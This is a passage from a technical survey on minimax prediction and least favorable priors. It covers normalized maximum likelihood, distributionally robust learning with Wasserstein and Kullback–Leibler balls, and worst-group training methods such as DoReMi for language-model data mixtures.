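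Jeffreys's prior has no such preference, and this can distort its weight on the parameters that matter. Mattingly and colleagues describe a model with one parameter, between 0 and 1, that the data measure well. The other parameters have a combined effect of at most about one standard deviation, which shrinks in proportion to the first parameter. Jeffreys's prior weights each value of the first parameter by the volume the others span at that value. With nine other parameters, it puts half its weight on values of the first above 0.93, although the data barely constrain those nine.

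The discrete prior also causes a problem for a user who keeps updating it. After one head and one tail, the two-toss prior leaves only the fair coin, so the user would give heads probability 1/2 forever, even after a thousand heads in a row. Mattingly and colleagues accept that such a prior will probably exclude the true parameter value, and that a further experiment may require a new prior instead of an update by Bayes' theorem. They regard the amount of data as part of the problem. On that view, the prior describes what an experiment can distinguish, and a user who expects more data should compute it for the larger experiment from the start.

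### When no prior over the models is enough

Redundancy assumes that one of the models produced the data. A stricter criterion drops this assumption and compares q on every individual sequence with whichever model fits that sequence best in hindsight. The *regret* of q on x is

log(max over θ of p_θ(x) / q(x)).

Yuri Shtarkov found the predictor with the smallest worst-case regret, called *normalized maximum likelihood* (NML). It assigns each sequence a probability equal to the sequence's maximized likelihood divided by S, the sum of the maximized likelihoods of all sequences. Its regret is therefore log S on every sequence. Because probabilities add up to 1, any other predictor gives some sequence a lower probability than NML does, and so has a higher regret on that sequence.

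For a single toss, the maximized likelihood is 1 for either outcome, so NML predicts 1/2, as before. For two tosses it is 1 for two heads or two tails and 1/4 for each mixed sequence. These add up to 2.5, and the predictors now differ:

| Predictor for two tosses | Probability of a second head after a first | Largest redundancy (bits) | Largest regret (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture under the capacity-achieving prior | 0.94 | 1.09 | 3.09 |
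| Mixture under Jeffreys's prior | 0.75 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| Normalized maximum likelihood | 0.80 | 1.32 | 1.32 |

In this example, NML is also the mixture under a Beta(1/3, 1/3) prior. *Bayesian Properties of Normalized Maximum Likelihood and its Fast Computation* (Barron, Roos and Watanabe, 2014) gives a case where no prior reproduces NML. There are three outcomes and three models, with probabilities (1/2, 1/2, 0), (0, 1/2, 1/2) and (2/7, 3/7, 2/7). The maximized likelihood is 1/2 for every outcome, so NML gives each a probability of 1/3. But all three models give the middle outcome a probability of at least 3/7, so every mixture of them does too. Writing NML as a weighted sum of the models requires weights of −2/3, −2/3 and 7/3. These weights are not a prior because two are negative, but such weights can still make computation easier.

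The minimax theorem still holds here. In the regret game, nature chooses a distribution over sequences, and the value of the game is the same whichever player moves first. The least favorable distribution is NML itself, so the robust predictor is a best response to a distribution of data, though that distribution need not be an average of the user's models.

For long sequences, the difference is often small. Takeuchi and Barron show that, for exponential families and away from the boundary, the mixture under Jeffreys's prior also has asymptotically minimax regret, which exceeds the minimax redundancy by d/2 nats. For other smooth families, no mixture of models within the family achieves this regret asymptotically, but giving a small weight to a slightly larger family is enough.

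In *Misspecified Universal Learning*, Vituri and Feder (2026) treat redundancy and regret as special cases of one problem. The data come from some distribution in a large set Φ, and the learner is compared with the best model in a smaller set Θ. Setting Φ equal to Θ gives redundancy, and letting Φ contain every distribution gives individual-sequence regret. For a given prior over Φ, the lowest achievable average regret is the mutual information minus the average divergence of the true distribution from its closest model in Θ. Putting prior weight outside Θ therefore raises this regret only if it increases the mutual information more than the average divergence. Under certain regularity conditions, the least favorable prior concentrates around Θ, and allowing the larger set hardly changes the minimax regret. Vituri and Feder compute least favorable priors with an extension of the Blahut–Arimoto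 algorithm.

### Predictors that have seen training data

Language models also predict under log loss, but they first train on many other sequences. Bondaschi and Gastpar study an idealized version of this setting, in which n training sequences and one test sequence are drawn independently from the same unknown model. They prove that the smallest worst-case redundancy on the test sequence equals the largest *conditional* mutual information, which measures what the test sequence reveals about θ beyond the training data. The minimax predictor updates the prior that attains this maximum on the training data, then predicts with the resulting mixture.

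This changes the prior even in the two-toss problem. If the first toss is training data and only the prediction of the second counts, the least favorable prior gives the two extreme coins 0.3 each and the fair coin 0.4. After a head, the minimax predictor gives another head a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.94, because it no longer needs to offset a loss on the first toss.

Bondaschi and Gastpar (2026), in *Batch Universal Prediction via Conditional Additive Smoothing*, study rules that predict coin flips by adding a constant β to the counts of heads and tails. With n training sequences, the redundancy on the test sequence is about ½ log(1 + 1/n) for moderately biased coins and β log(1 + 1/n) for a coin that always lands the same way. These match at β = 1/2, which corresponds to Jeffreys's prior, but the redundancy is then slightly higher for coins so biased that the rarer side turns up only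 a few times in the training data. For large n, the best constant is about 0.509, and the worst-case redundancy is about 0.509/n in nats. Any prior gives a lower bound on the minimax value, and their earlier paper used the uniform prior to obtain a bound of about 0.5/n when the sequences also grow longer. Comparing the two values shows that the additive rule is within 2 percent of minimax for large n, without requiring the least favorable prior.

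Training a neural network on sequences from many sources is the Bayesian version of the problem. The network's expected loss is the loss of the Bayes mixture plus the network's divergence from that mixture, by the same split that gave the mutual information above. Training reduces this divergence, which moves the network toward the mixture for whatever prior generated the training sequences. A network trained on coins drawn from Jeffreys's prior would learn to give heads a probability of 0.75 after seeing one head. But as *Learning Source Structure* (2026) notes, a Bayes mixture is the best predictor only on average under its own prior, whereas minimax codes limit redundancy or regret across a class of sources. A trained network is therefore sure to be minimax only if its training prior is least favorable. Even then it is only approximately minimax, because, as *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*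 (2026) points out, limited capacity and imperfect optimization keep trained networks from matching the ideal mixture.

The least favorable prior can also be a distribution over trained models. *MOSAIC* (2024), a method for detecting machine-written text, runs the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm on several language models at each position in a text, with the models in place of the parameters and the next token in place of the data. By the capacity theorem, the resulting weighted average of the models' predictions has the smallest worst-case redundancy relative to any one of the models.

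Vodrahalli and Wu (2026), in *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*, study whether a network trained on one distribution can be robust against an opponent who chooses the sequence. The model predicts the opponent's next action, and a user acts on the prediction. Regret is the user's loss relative to the best fixed action in hindsight. Some training distributions lead to high regret. But if the model can use the entire history, every distribution is extremely close to one that guarantees low average regret, so the model can be made robust with almost no loss of predictive accuracy. If the model sees only a limited number of recent actions, some distributions are far from every distribution with that guarantee.

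## Distributionally robust learning as a game with an equilibrium, from 2016

Universal prediction starts from a list of models that might have produced the data. In much of machine learning, the user has no such list, only a training sample. Distributionally robust learning therefore builds the ambiguity set around the sample. Let P̂ be the distribution that gives each of the n training examples probability 1/n. The user chooses a model θ to minimize

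max over Q in the set of E_Q[ℓ(θ, Z)],

where ℓ(θ, Z) is the loss of the model on an example Z, such as an image with its label.

### Reweighting examples and moving them

The most common ambiguity sets are balls around P̂. A *divergence ball* contains every distribution whose divergence from P̂ is at most some radius ρ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite for any distribution that gives probability to an example outside the sample, so with this divergence nature can only reweight the training examples.

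A *Wasserstein ball* instead limits the transport cost between P̂ and Q. A transport plan turns P̂ into Q by specifying how much probability to move from each point ẑ to each point z, at a cost of c(z, ẑ) per unit. The transport cost is the smallest total cost of any plan. If c is a distance, the transport cost is called the Wasserstein distance. If c is a squared distance, the square root of the transport cost is the type-2 Wasserstein distance.

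Suppose there are two training examples, at 0 and 10, each with probability 1/2. Moving all the probability at 10 to 12 gives a Wasserstein-1 distance of 1/2 × 2 = 1 from the original distribution, but an infinite Kullback–Leibler divergence. Changing the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4 also gives a Wasserstein-1 distance of 1, because a probability of 0.1 moves a distance of 10, but the divergence is only 0.02.

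The user can adapt the cost to the problem. For example, if changing a label has infinite cost, nature can alter only the features. If every move costs 1 whatever the distance, the transport cost equals the total variation distance.

### Conditions for an equilibrium

Expected loss is linear in Q, and both kinds of ball are convex. Minimax theorems such as Sion's therefore apply if the models form a convex set, the loss is convex in θ, and one side of the game has suitable compactness and continuity. Shafiee and colleagues prove a version for transport balls that treats the two sides separately. Apart from some mild continuity and finiteness conditions:

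- If, for some Q in the ball, the models with expected loss below any given limit form a compact set, then the upper and lower values are equal and a robust model exists.
- If the transport cost grows fast enough to make the ball compact, and the loss grows more slowly with distance than the cost does, then the values are equal and a least favorable distribution exists.

When both conditions hold, the robust model and the least favorable distribution form a saddle point.

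The growth condition prevents nature from gaining by moving tiny amounts of probability very far away. Suppose the sample is a single example at 0, the only available model has loss √(1 + z²) at the point z, and the transport cost is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. In a ball of radius ε, nature can move probability 1/k to the point kε. As k grows, the expected loss approaches 1 + ε, but no distribution in the ball reaches it, so there is no least favorable distribution.

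If a saddle point exists, ordinary training on unlimited data from the least favorable distribution Q\* could produce the robust model. Least squares, logistic regression and linear support vector machines meet the convexity requirement, but neural networks generally do not.

### Which prior the distribution stands for

Q\* is a distribution over examples, whereas a Bayesian who doesn't know the test distribution would have a prior w over distributions. The two are connected by averaging. If the user must fix the model before learning any more about which distribution holds, its expected loss under w is

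sum over Q of w(Q) E_Q[ℓ(θ, Z)] = E_Q̄[ℓ(θ, Z)], where Q̄ = sum over Q of w(Q) Q.

The prior affects the choice of model only through its average Q̄. All priors over distributions whose average is the least favorable distribution Q\* therefore lead to the same choice, including priors that give weight to distributions outside the ambiguity set.

For example, someone who is certain that an event has probability 0.3 and someone who thinks 0.1 and 0.5 equally likely should both forecast 0.3 under squared error. The two priors lead to different choices only if the user can learn something and choose again. If the event occurs and both people then forecast an independent repetition, the first stays at 0.3 and the second moves to 0.43.

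An ordinary prior is fixed before the user sees any data, but Q\* depends on the training sample because the ball is centered on that sample. Q\* plays the role of a Bayesian's predictive distribution after training, and there may be no single prior that would produce the matching Q\* for every sample.

Suppose the user sees ten coin tosses, treats as possible any probability of heads within 0.1 of the observed frequency, and forecasts the next toss under squared error. The least favorable probability is the one in this range closest to 1/2, and the robust forecast equals it. The forecast is therefore 0.4 after three heads and 0.5 after four, five or six. A Bayesian who treats the tosses as independent given the coin's bias would raise the forecast with each additional head, unless their prior allows only one bias strictly between 0 and 1, in which case they would make the same forecast after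 three heads as after four. So no prior on the bias matches the robust forecasts.

### Exponential weights in a Kullback–Leibler ball

For a fixed model with losses ℓ₁, …, ℓ_n on the training examples, the worst case in a Kullback–Leibler ball has the same exponential form as the worst prior in the labor supply example. For a number λ > 0, let q^λ be the distribution that weights each example in proportion to exp(ℓᵢ/λ). Any weights q then satisfy

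sum over i of qᵢℓᵢ = λ log((1/n) sum over i of exp(ℓᵢ/λ)) + λD(q‖P̂) − λD(q‖q^λ).

The first term on the right does not depend on q. Inside the ball, the second is at most λρ, and the third is never positive. If λ is chosen so that D(q^λ‖P̂) = ρ, then q^λ reaches both limits and is the only worst case. A larger ball means a smaller λ and more weight on the examples with high losses. (If the ball is large enough to put all the weight on the examples with the highest loss, nature does so.)

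As in the two-state problem, a worst-case distribution for the robust model need not be least favorable. But if the game has a saddle point and the robust model has only one worst-case distribution, that distribution is the least favorable one. The exponential weights at the robust model then give the distribution for which that model is Bayes-optimal.

The argument fails when worst cases tie. Suppose there are two training examples, with losses θ² and 4(θ − 1)²:

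| Radius ρ | Robust θ | Losses on the two examples | Exponential weights | Least favorable weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.64 and 0.16 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 0.020 | 0.73 | 0.53 and 0.30 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.60 and 0.40 |
| 0.057 or more | 0.67 | 0.44 and 0.44 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.67 and 0.33 |

In the last row, the robust model has equal losses, so the formula gives equal weights for any λ. Under equal weights the best model would be 0.80, but the robust model is 0.67. Every distribution in the ball is a worst case for the robust model, but it is the best model under only one of them.

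The exponential form also explains why Kullback–Leibler protection can leave a rule unchanged. Suppose the user estimates a signal from a measurement under squared error, and nature can pick any joint distribution within a Kullback–Leibler ball around a normal one. *Bridging Bayesian and Minimax Mean Square Error Estimation* (Nguyen, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work showing that the Bayes estimator for the original normal distribution remains optimal. Its error is normal with mean zero and independent of the measurement. Multiplying the density by exp(error²/λ) increases the variance of the error, but the error still averages zero for each measurement, so no other estimator does better. The user therefore can't improve the estimator by changing the size of the ball.

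### Normal distributions and transport balls

The answer changes when nature can move probability mass. Nguyen and colleagues study measurements of the form y = Hx + w, where x is an unknown signal, H is a known matrix and w is noise. Nature chooses a distribution for x within type-2 Wasserstein distance ρ_x of a given normal distribution, and a distribution for w within distance ρ_w of another normal distribution. The signal and the noise must be independent. The user fixes both normal distributions and both radii before seeing y, so the distribution of x is an ordinary prior.

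Nguyen and colleagues prove that this game has a saddle point, in which nature's distributions are normal and the estimator is affine (a matrix times y plus a constant). A general minimax theorem does not directly give this result, because the ambiguity set isn't convex. Mixing two pairs of independent distributions usually makes the signal and the noise dependent. The proof instead traps the game between two simpler ones:

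1. In the first game, the statistician may use only affine estimators, and nature may use any independent pair whose means and covariances are close enough to the original ones. Closeness here means the Gelbrich distance, which depends only on means and covariances and never exceeds the Wasserstein distance. Both changes help nature, so the upper value of this game is at least that of the original.
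2. In the second game, nature moves first and may use only normal distributions with the original means. This restriction hurts nature, so the value of this game is at most the lower value of the original. The best reply to normal distributions is affine, and the Wasserstein distance between two normal distributions equals their Gelbrich distance.
3. Both games therefore reduce to choosing matrices. The average risk is linear in the covariances and convex in the estimator's coefficients, and the allowed covariances form compact convex sets. Sion's theorem then shows that the two games have the same value, which must also be the upper and lower value of the original.

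With a single signal and H = 1, nature increases each standard deviation by the full radius, because the distance between two normal distributions with the same mean is the difference between their standard deviations. The table applies this to the earlier example, where the prior has mean 10 and variance 4 and the noise has variance 1.

| Signal radius | Noise radius | Least favorable standard deviations (signal, noise) | Estimate after observing 15 | Worst average risk |
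|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 and 1 | 14.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 and 1 | 14.31 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 and 1.5 | 13.20 | 1.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 and 1.5 | 13.68 | 1.65 |

Doubt about the prior makes the user rely more on the observation, and doubt about the noise makes them rely on it less.

If the signal and the noise need only be uncorrelated, the result extends to other elliptical distributions, some of which have much heavier tails than the normal. The robust estimator depends only on the original means and covariances, while the least favorable distribution takes its shape from the original one. The same estimator can therefore be Bayes for a normal prior in one problem and for a heavy-tailed prior in another.

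In high dimensions, Nguyen and colleagues find the least favorable covariances first and compute the estimator from them. They use a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm to maximize the same kind of concave function that mirror ascent maximizes for a bounded normal mean. Each step replaces the function with a linear approximation, finds the allowed covariances that maximize the approximation, and moves part of the way toward them. Finding these covariances requires only a one-dimensional search for each of the two matrices. The algorithm reached high accuracy in about 20 steps with 1,000 dimensions, whereas a general-purpose solver ran out of memory above 100 dimensions.

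They also tested how well the estimators work when the user has to estimate the covariances. In each of 100 simulations, the signal and the noise had 50 dimensions, and the user had 100 samples of each. The table gives the average risk in excess of the best possible under the true distributions.

| Estimator | Excess average risk |
|---|---|
| Bayes estimator for the estimated distributions | 16.7 |
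| One Wasserstein ball, ignoring independence | 13.1 |
| Wasserstein ball for the signal only | 13.2 |
| Wasserstein ball for the noise only | 6.0 |
| Separate balls for the signal and the noise | 2.2 |

The figures for the robust estimators use the radii that performed best against the true distributions, so they show how much a good radius can help. A real user could not choose the radii this way, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that cross-validation is impossible if the user never observes the signal.

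### Estimating a whole function

*Distributionally Robust Gaussian Process Regression and Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Zhang, Blanchet and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach to estimating an entire function from noisy readings at finitely many points. The readings can also be of a linear transformation of the function. For example, the method can estimate the initial temperatures in an object from later ones. The starting prior is a *Gaussian process*, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. Nature can choose any joint distribution of function and noise within a Wasserstein ball.

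The upper and lower values of this game are equal. If the radius is positive but below a certain limit, the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which nature's distribution is Gaussian and the estimator is affine in the readings. Zhang and colleagues compute it by solving a sequence of finite-dimensional problems, using an adaptation of the Frank–Wolfe method.

The choice of ball matters more here than with finitely many unknowns. A prior over functions includes an assumption about their smoothness, which may be wrong. A distribution with finite Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior gives zero probability to any set of functions that has zero probability under the prior, so its functions are typically just as smooth. A ball defined by moving probability can include distributions over rougher functions, and the user can choose how strongly to penalize roughness. In the numerical examples,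 the least favorable distributions are more uncertain than the original prior in regions with few readings.

### What nature's equilibrium data look like

Shafiee and colleagues compute least favorable distributions directly from training samples. Their method applies if the loss is the maximum of finitely many functions, each convex in the model and concave in the example, and the transport cost is convex in the example's new position. Under some further technical conditions, the robust model and the least favorable distribution can then both be found by solving finite convex optimization problems. Nature splits each training example into at most as many pieces as there are functions in the loss and moves each piece separately. If the possible examples form a compact set, or the cost grows faster than linearly with distance, the solution is an actual distribution. Otherwise, a piece with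 vanishing probability may move to infinity.

One application is the linear support vector machine. An example has features x and a label y of 1 or −1, and a classifier θ has the *hinge loss* max(0, 1 − yθ·x). Nature can move the features by an average distance of at most ε but cannot change the labels. If the features are unbounded, the robust classifier minimizes the average training loss plus ε times a norm of θ, which is a standard form of regularization. Because of the saddle point, this classifier also minimizes the average hinge loss, without regularization, on the least favorable data.

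Nature selects as much probability as it is allowed to make uninformative and moves the selected examples until yx averages zero over them. Then yθ·x also averages zero over these examples for every θ, so their average hinge loss is at least 1. Every classifier's expected loss is therefore at least the selected probability.

Suppose there are two training examples, x = 1 with label 1 and x = −1 with label −1, and a budget of 0.2. The robust classifier is θ = 1, with a worst-case loss of 0.2. Nature can inflict this loss on it in many ways, including these three:

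| Nature's use of the budget | Lowest expected loss of any classifier | Classifiers that achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Move both examples 0.2 closer to 0 | 0 | θ of 1.25 or more |
| Move a fifth of each example's probability to 0 | 0.2 | θ of 1 or more |
| Move a fifth of the first example's probability to −1 | 0.2 | θ = 1 |

All three distributions are worst cases for θ = 1, but only the second and third are least favorable. The first is not because retraining on it would give a different classifier with zero loss on that distribution. Only the third uniquely identifies the robust classifier. Shafiee and colleagues show that a support vector machine can have infinitely many least favorable distributions, because nature can use the same budget on one selected example or spread it over several.

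They then used ten training images of handwritten 3s and 8s to compare a worst-case distribution for the robust classifier with a least favorable distribution, computing both for several budgets. The worst-case images differed from the originals in a few pixels that looked like noise. Some images in the least favorable distribution could deceive even a person, including an 8 that nature had changed to look like a 3. Shafiee and colleagues suggest that this is because nature's equilibrium strategy has to fool every classifier, not just the robust one.

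The hinge loss supports that explanation. Since yx must average zero over the selected probability, the 3s and 8s in it must have the same probability-weighted sum, which pushes each class toward the other. Against a single fixed classifier, nature only has to change the pixels that classifier relies on. The evidence about human perception is slight because the researchers only inspected a few images themselves. They also propose using the least favorable distribution to generate adversarial examples that should work against many models, but they do not test whether training on such examples makes other models more robust.

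## Worst-group training as ordinary training on a reweighted mixture, from 2019

Users often worry less about individual examples than about the proportions of different kinds of examples. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), for instance, groups patients by the combination of medical tests they have had. Each group's size reflects how often doctors ordered that combination in the past, and doctors may order tests differently in the future.

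Worst-group training divides the data into m groups and minimizes the largest of the group risks R₁(θ), …, R_m(θ). This is Wald's problem with the groups as its finitely many states. A prior over the groups is a list q of nonnegative weights that add up to 1. As before, the largest risk equals the largest average risk over all priors, so minimizing it also minimizes the worst-case risk over all mixtures of the groups.

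### The least favorable weights

Suppose the loss is convex in θ and the models form a compact convex set. Then there are least favorable weights q\*, and a robust model θ\* must meet the two conditions derived earlier for finitely many states:

- θ\* minimizes the average risk under the weights q\*, so ordinary training on that mixture could produce it.
- Only groups with the largest risk receive weight.

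Conversely, any model and weights that meet both conditions solve the problem, by the guess-and-check argument. If the risks are differentiable and θ\* is not on the boundary, the first condition means that the weighted gradients of the group risks sum to zero.

For example, suppose the user predicts a single number c for everyone under squared error. Outcomes in group 1 have mean 0 and variance 3, and those in group 2 have mean 2 and variance 1. The risks are c² + 3 and (c − 2)² + 1, which are equal at c = 0.5. If group 1 has weight q, the best prediction is the mixture's mean, 2(1 − q), which equals 0.5 when q = 3/4. The table shows what happens as group 1 gets noisier.

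| Variance in group 1 | Robust prediction c | Risks of the two groups | Least favorable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 3.25 and 3.25 | 3/4 and 1/4 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 4.06 and 4.06 | 7/8 and 1/8 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 and 5 | 1 and 0 |

Once the variance reaches 5, all the weight goes to group 1. With a variance of 6, training with equal weights would give c = 1 and risks of 7 and 2. The robust prediction lowers the first risk by 1 and raises the second by 3.

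### Raising the weights during training

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, update the model and the weights together. Each step of their algorithm does the following:

1. Pick a group at random and draw one of its examples.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × the model's loss on the example), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
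3. Change the model's parameters to reduce its loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

The weights change as in mirror ascent for the bounded normal mean, but the model takes a small step instead of moving all the way to the Bayes rule. For convex problems with bounded losses and gradients, the model averaged over T steps has an expected worst-group risk that exceeds the minimum by order 1/√T.

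They applied the algorithm to neural networks, whose training losses are not convex, on three datasets with misleading cues. In Waterbirds, 95 percent of the waterbirds in the training data appear against water, and only 56 of 4,795 photographs show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond from dark hair, and only 1,387 of 162,770 faces are of blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and words such as "never" are much more common in contradictions.

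With standard settings, both ordinary and worst-group training reached at least 99 percent accuracy on every group in the training data. On test data, both had a worst-group accuracy of only 41 percent on CelebA. Worst-group training raised worst-group accuracy by less than a percentage point on MultiNLI, but from 60 to 77 percent on Waterbirds.

The results changed when Sagawa and colleagues kept the models from fitting the training data perfectly. A penalty on large parameters, 1,000 times the usual strength, raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA to 86.7 percent for worst-group training, compared with 37.8 percent for ordinary training. Stopping training early had a similar effect. The next table compares the methods, each tuned for worst-group accuracy on validation data.

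| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, equal group weights | Worst group, worst-group training | Average, ordinary training | Average, worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

Giving the groups equal weight did nearly as well on the images but failed on MultiNLI. Equal weights are least favorable only by coincidence, as the two-group example shows.

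Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test performance. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried adding C/√n_g, where C is a constant, to the training loss of a group with n_g examples. This shifts weight toward small groups, just as extra noise shifted weight toward group 1 in the example. On Waterbirds with a strong penalty, it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 percent.

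The user has to choose the groups, but an imperfect choice can still help. When the researchers replaced gender in CelebA with whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes for a total of 64 groups, accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was still 78.9 percent.

### When a model fits every training example

A model with zero loss on every training example minimizes the average loss under any weights, and its largest group loss is also zero. If such a model exists, all weights are least favorable for the training data, and every model that fits that data perfectly is robust on it. Which of these models is learned then depends on the training method, and they can perform very differently on new data.

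Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, had already shown that the weights can have little effect. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected the predictions early on, but the effect had largely disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. For each weighting, they took a majority vote over nine random starts, and on average 82 percent of the differently weighted models agreed about a test image. Networks with the same class weights but different random starts agreed 78 percent of the time. A penalty on large parameters restored some of the effect, but dropout, another common form of regularization, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated several of these experiments and reached the same conclusion.

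The reason is easiest to see in a linear model with more parameters than training examples. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, consider gradient descent on the squared error, with weights qᵢ that may change during training:

θ ← θ − η × sum over i of qᵢ (θ · xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

Every step adds some combination of the inputs xᵢ to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one model that fits all the data can be reached this way from a given starting point. If the training loss goes to zero, training therefore converges to that model whatever the weights are, although the weights affect the steps it takes to get there.

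Suppose the inputs are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), with outputs 3 and 0. Training that starts from zero ends at θ = (2, −1, 1) under any fixed positive weights if the steps are small enough. The model (3, 0, 0) fits the data equally well, but no choice of weights leads to it.

Classification with log loss is slightly different because the parameters keep growing. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) analyzes how the effect of fixed weights fades once a model can separate the classes. For linear classifiers, the parameters approach the direction of the classifier with the widest margin between the classes, whatever the weights are. Zhai and colleagues extend this result to weights that change during training, including those of worst-group training.

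They also prove a version for very wide neural networks under squared error. If a penalized model still has an average training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of ordinary unpenalized training by at most order √ε. A penalty must therefore noticeably worsen the fit before the weights can matter, which matches what Sagawa and colleagues found. The theory assumes training continues indefinitely, so it doesn't rule out gains from early stopping. Zhai and colleagues cite evidence that such gains are usually small in real applications.

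These results are consistent with the minimax theorem, whose guarantee covers mixtures of the groups' training examples. A perfect fit satisfies that guarantee without ensuring good performance on new examples. The weights have more influence when no model can fit perfectly, as in predicting the next word of a text, where some uncertainty always remains.

### Noisy groups and limits on the weights

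In federated learning, many devices, such as phones, contribute to one model without pooling their data. Standard methods weight each device by how much data it supplies, which may differ from how much people use the model on that device. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, instead train for the worst mixture of the devices' distributions. They describe this as a game in which nature's equilibrium choice is the "hardest domain mixture weights".

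In one of their examples, two clients have equal amounts of data. Client A's label is always 1, while client B's is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Ordinary training gives label 1 a probability of 3/4, so client B's expected log loss is 0.84. The robust prediction is 1/2, which gives both clients a log loss of 0.69.

The two clients tie for the largest risk here, but the least favorable distribution puts all the weight on client B. Having the largest risk is therefore necessary for a group to receive weight, but not sufficient. The robust model also captures nothing that could be learned about client A, because client B's labels are pure noise and no model can bring the loss on client B below 0.69.

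Mohri and colleagues tested their method on a language model for documents and conversations, measuring perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per word. Compared with training on all the data together, worst-case training lowered perplexity on documents from 97 to 86 and raised it on conversations from 63 to 78.

Their theory also gives a reason to limit the weights. The bound on the error from finite samples grows with the sum of q_g²/n_g, where group g has weight q_g and n_g examples. If one group gets all the weight, the bound is no better than it would be with only that group's examples. They therefore penalize weights that differ greatly from the groups' shares of the data.

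*Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) uses a similar penalty to train speech models, equal to λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the weights from equal weights. As in a Kullback–Leibler ball, the worst weights for a given model are proportional to exp(R_g/λ). In the first row of the two-group example, the penalty with λ = 1 changes the weights from 3/4 and 1/4 to 0.66 and 0.34, and the prediction from 0.5 to 0.67.

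A few bad examples can also make a group look hard. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), on training one model to imitate several others, notes that outliers tend to dominate the worst case and suggests combining worst-group training with estimators such as Huber's. Huber's method limits the influence of extreme observations, whereas worst-group training gives high losses more weight.

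### DoReMi

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, use worst-group training to choose a mixture and then discard the robust model. Their aim is to decide how much web text, code, encyclopedia text and so on to use in training a language model:

1. Train a small reference model on the default mixture.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm. The loss for each domain is the *excess loss*, meaning the proxy's loss minus the reference model's. Average the domain weights over all the training steps.
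3. Train a large model in the ordinary way on data sampled according to those weights.

Using the excess loss keeps noisy domains from dominating the mixture. In the two-group example, subtracting each group's lowest possible risk leaves c² and (c − 2)². The robust prediction is then 1 and the weights are equal, however noisy group 1 is. In the two-client example, the excess log loss is the redundancy of universal prediction. The robust model gives label 1 a probability of 0.8, and the least favorable weights are 0.6 for client A and 0.4 for client B. DoReMi only approximates the excess loss, because it subtracts the loss of a reference model, which is not the lowest possible.

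Xie and colleagues tested the method on the Pile, a text collection with 22 domains. The reference and proxy models had 280 million parameters each, and the large model had 8 billion. Choosing the weights took 8 percent as much computation as training the large model. The share of one web-text domain rose from 11 to 61 percent, and that of medical papers from PubMed Central fell from 11 to 0.5 percent. On five question-answering and text-completion tasks, the large model's average accuracy was 6.5 percentage points higher than that of a model trained with the default weights. It took 75,000 steps to match the accuracy that the other model reached after 200,000.

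Perplexity also improved in all 22 domains, including those with less weight than before. A better balance between domains cannot explain this, because the default mixture gives every domain some weight. A model with the lowest possible average loss on that mixture would therefore be admissible, and no model of the same kind could beat it in every domain. The default model had not reached that lowest loss, and the new mixture helped the large model learn more in the same number of steps. Xie and colleagues suggest that very easy and very unpredictable domains need few examples, so more of the training can go to the others.

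It's also doubtful that the weights are least favorable. When the reference and proxy models had 1 billion parameters, the method mainly increased the weight of a different web-text domain. That proxy had higher perplexity than an ordinary model of the same size in every domain, so it was far from robust. Even so, a new 1-billion-parameter model trained with its domain weights did better than the ordinary model in 19 domains. Checking how close such weights are to least favorable would require knowing the lowest loss that any model can achieve on the mixture, and there is no practical way to compute this for a large network.

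Researchers have since applied the same idea to later stages of training. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups prompts by difficulty while training language models to reason. Theory covers much simpler models, such as the single neuron studied in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026), which proposes testing its weight updates on data mixtures for language models.

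### How much data the worst group requires

The goal of *multi-distribution learning* is to find a model whose largest risk over k distributions is within ε of the lowest possible. The number of examples this takes depends on the VC dimension d, which measures how flexible the class of models is. Learning from one distribution takes about d/ε² examples, so learning from k distributions separately takes about dk/ε².

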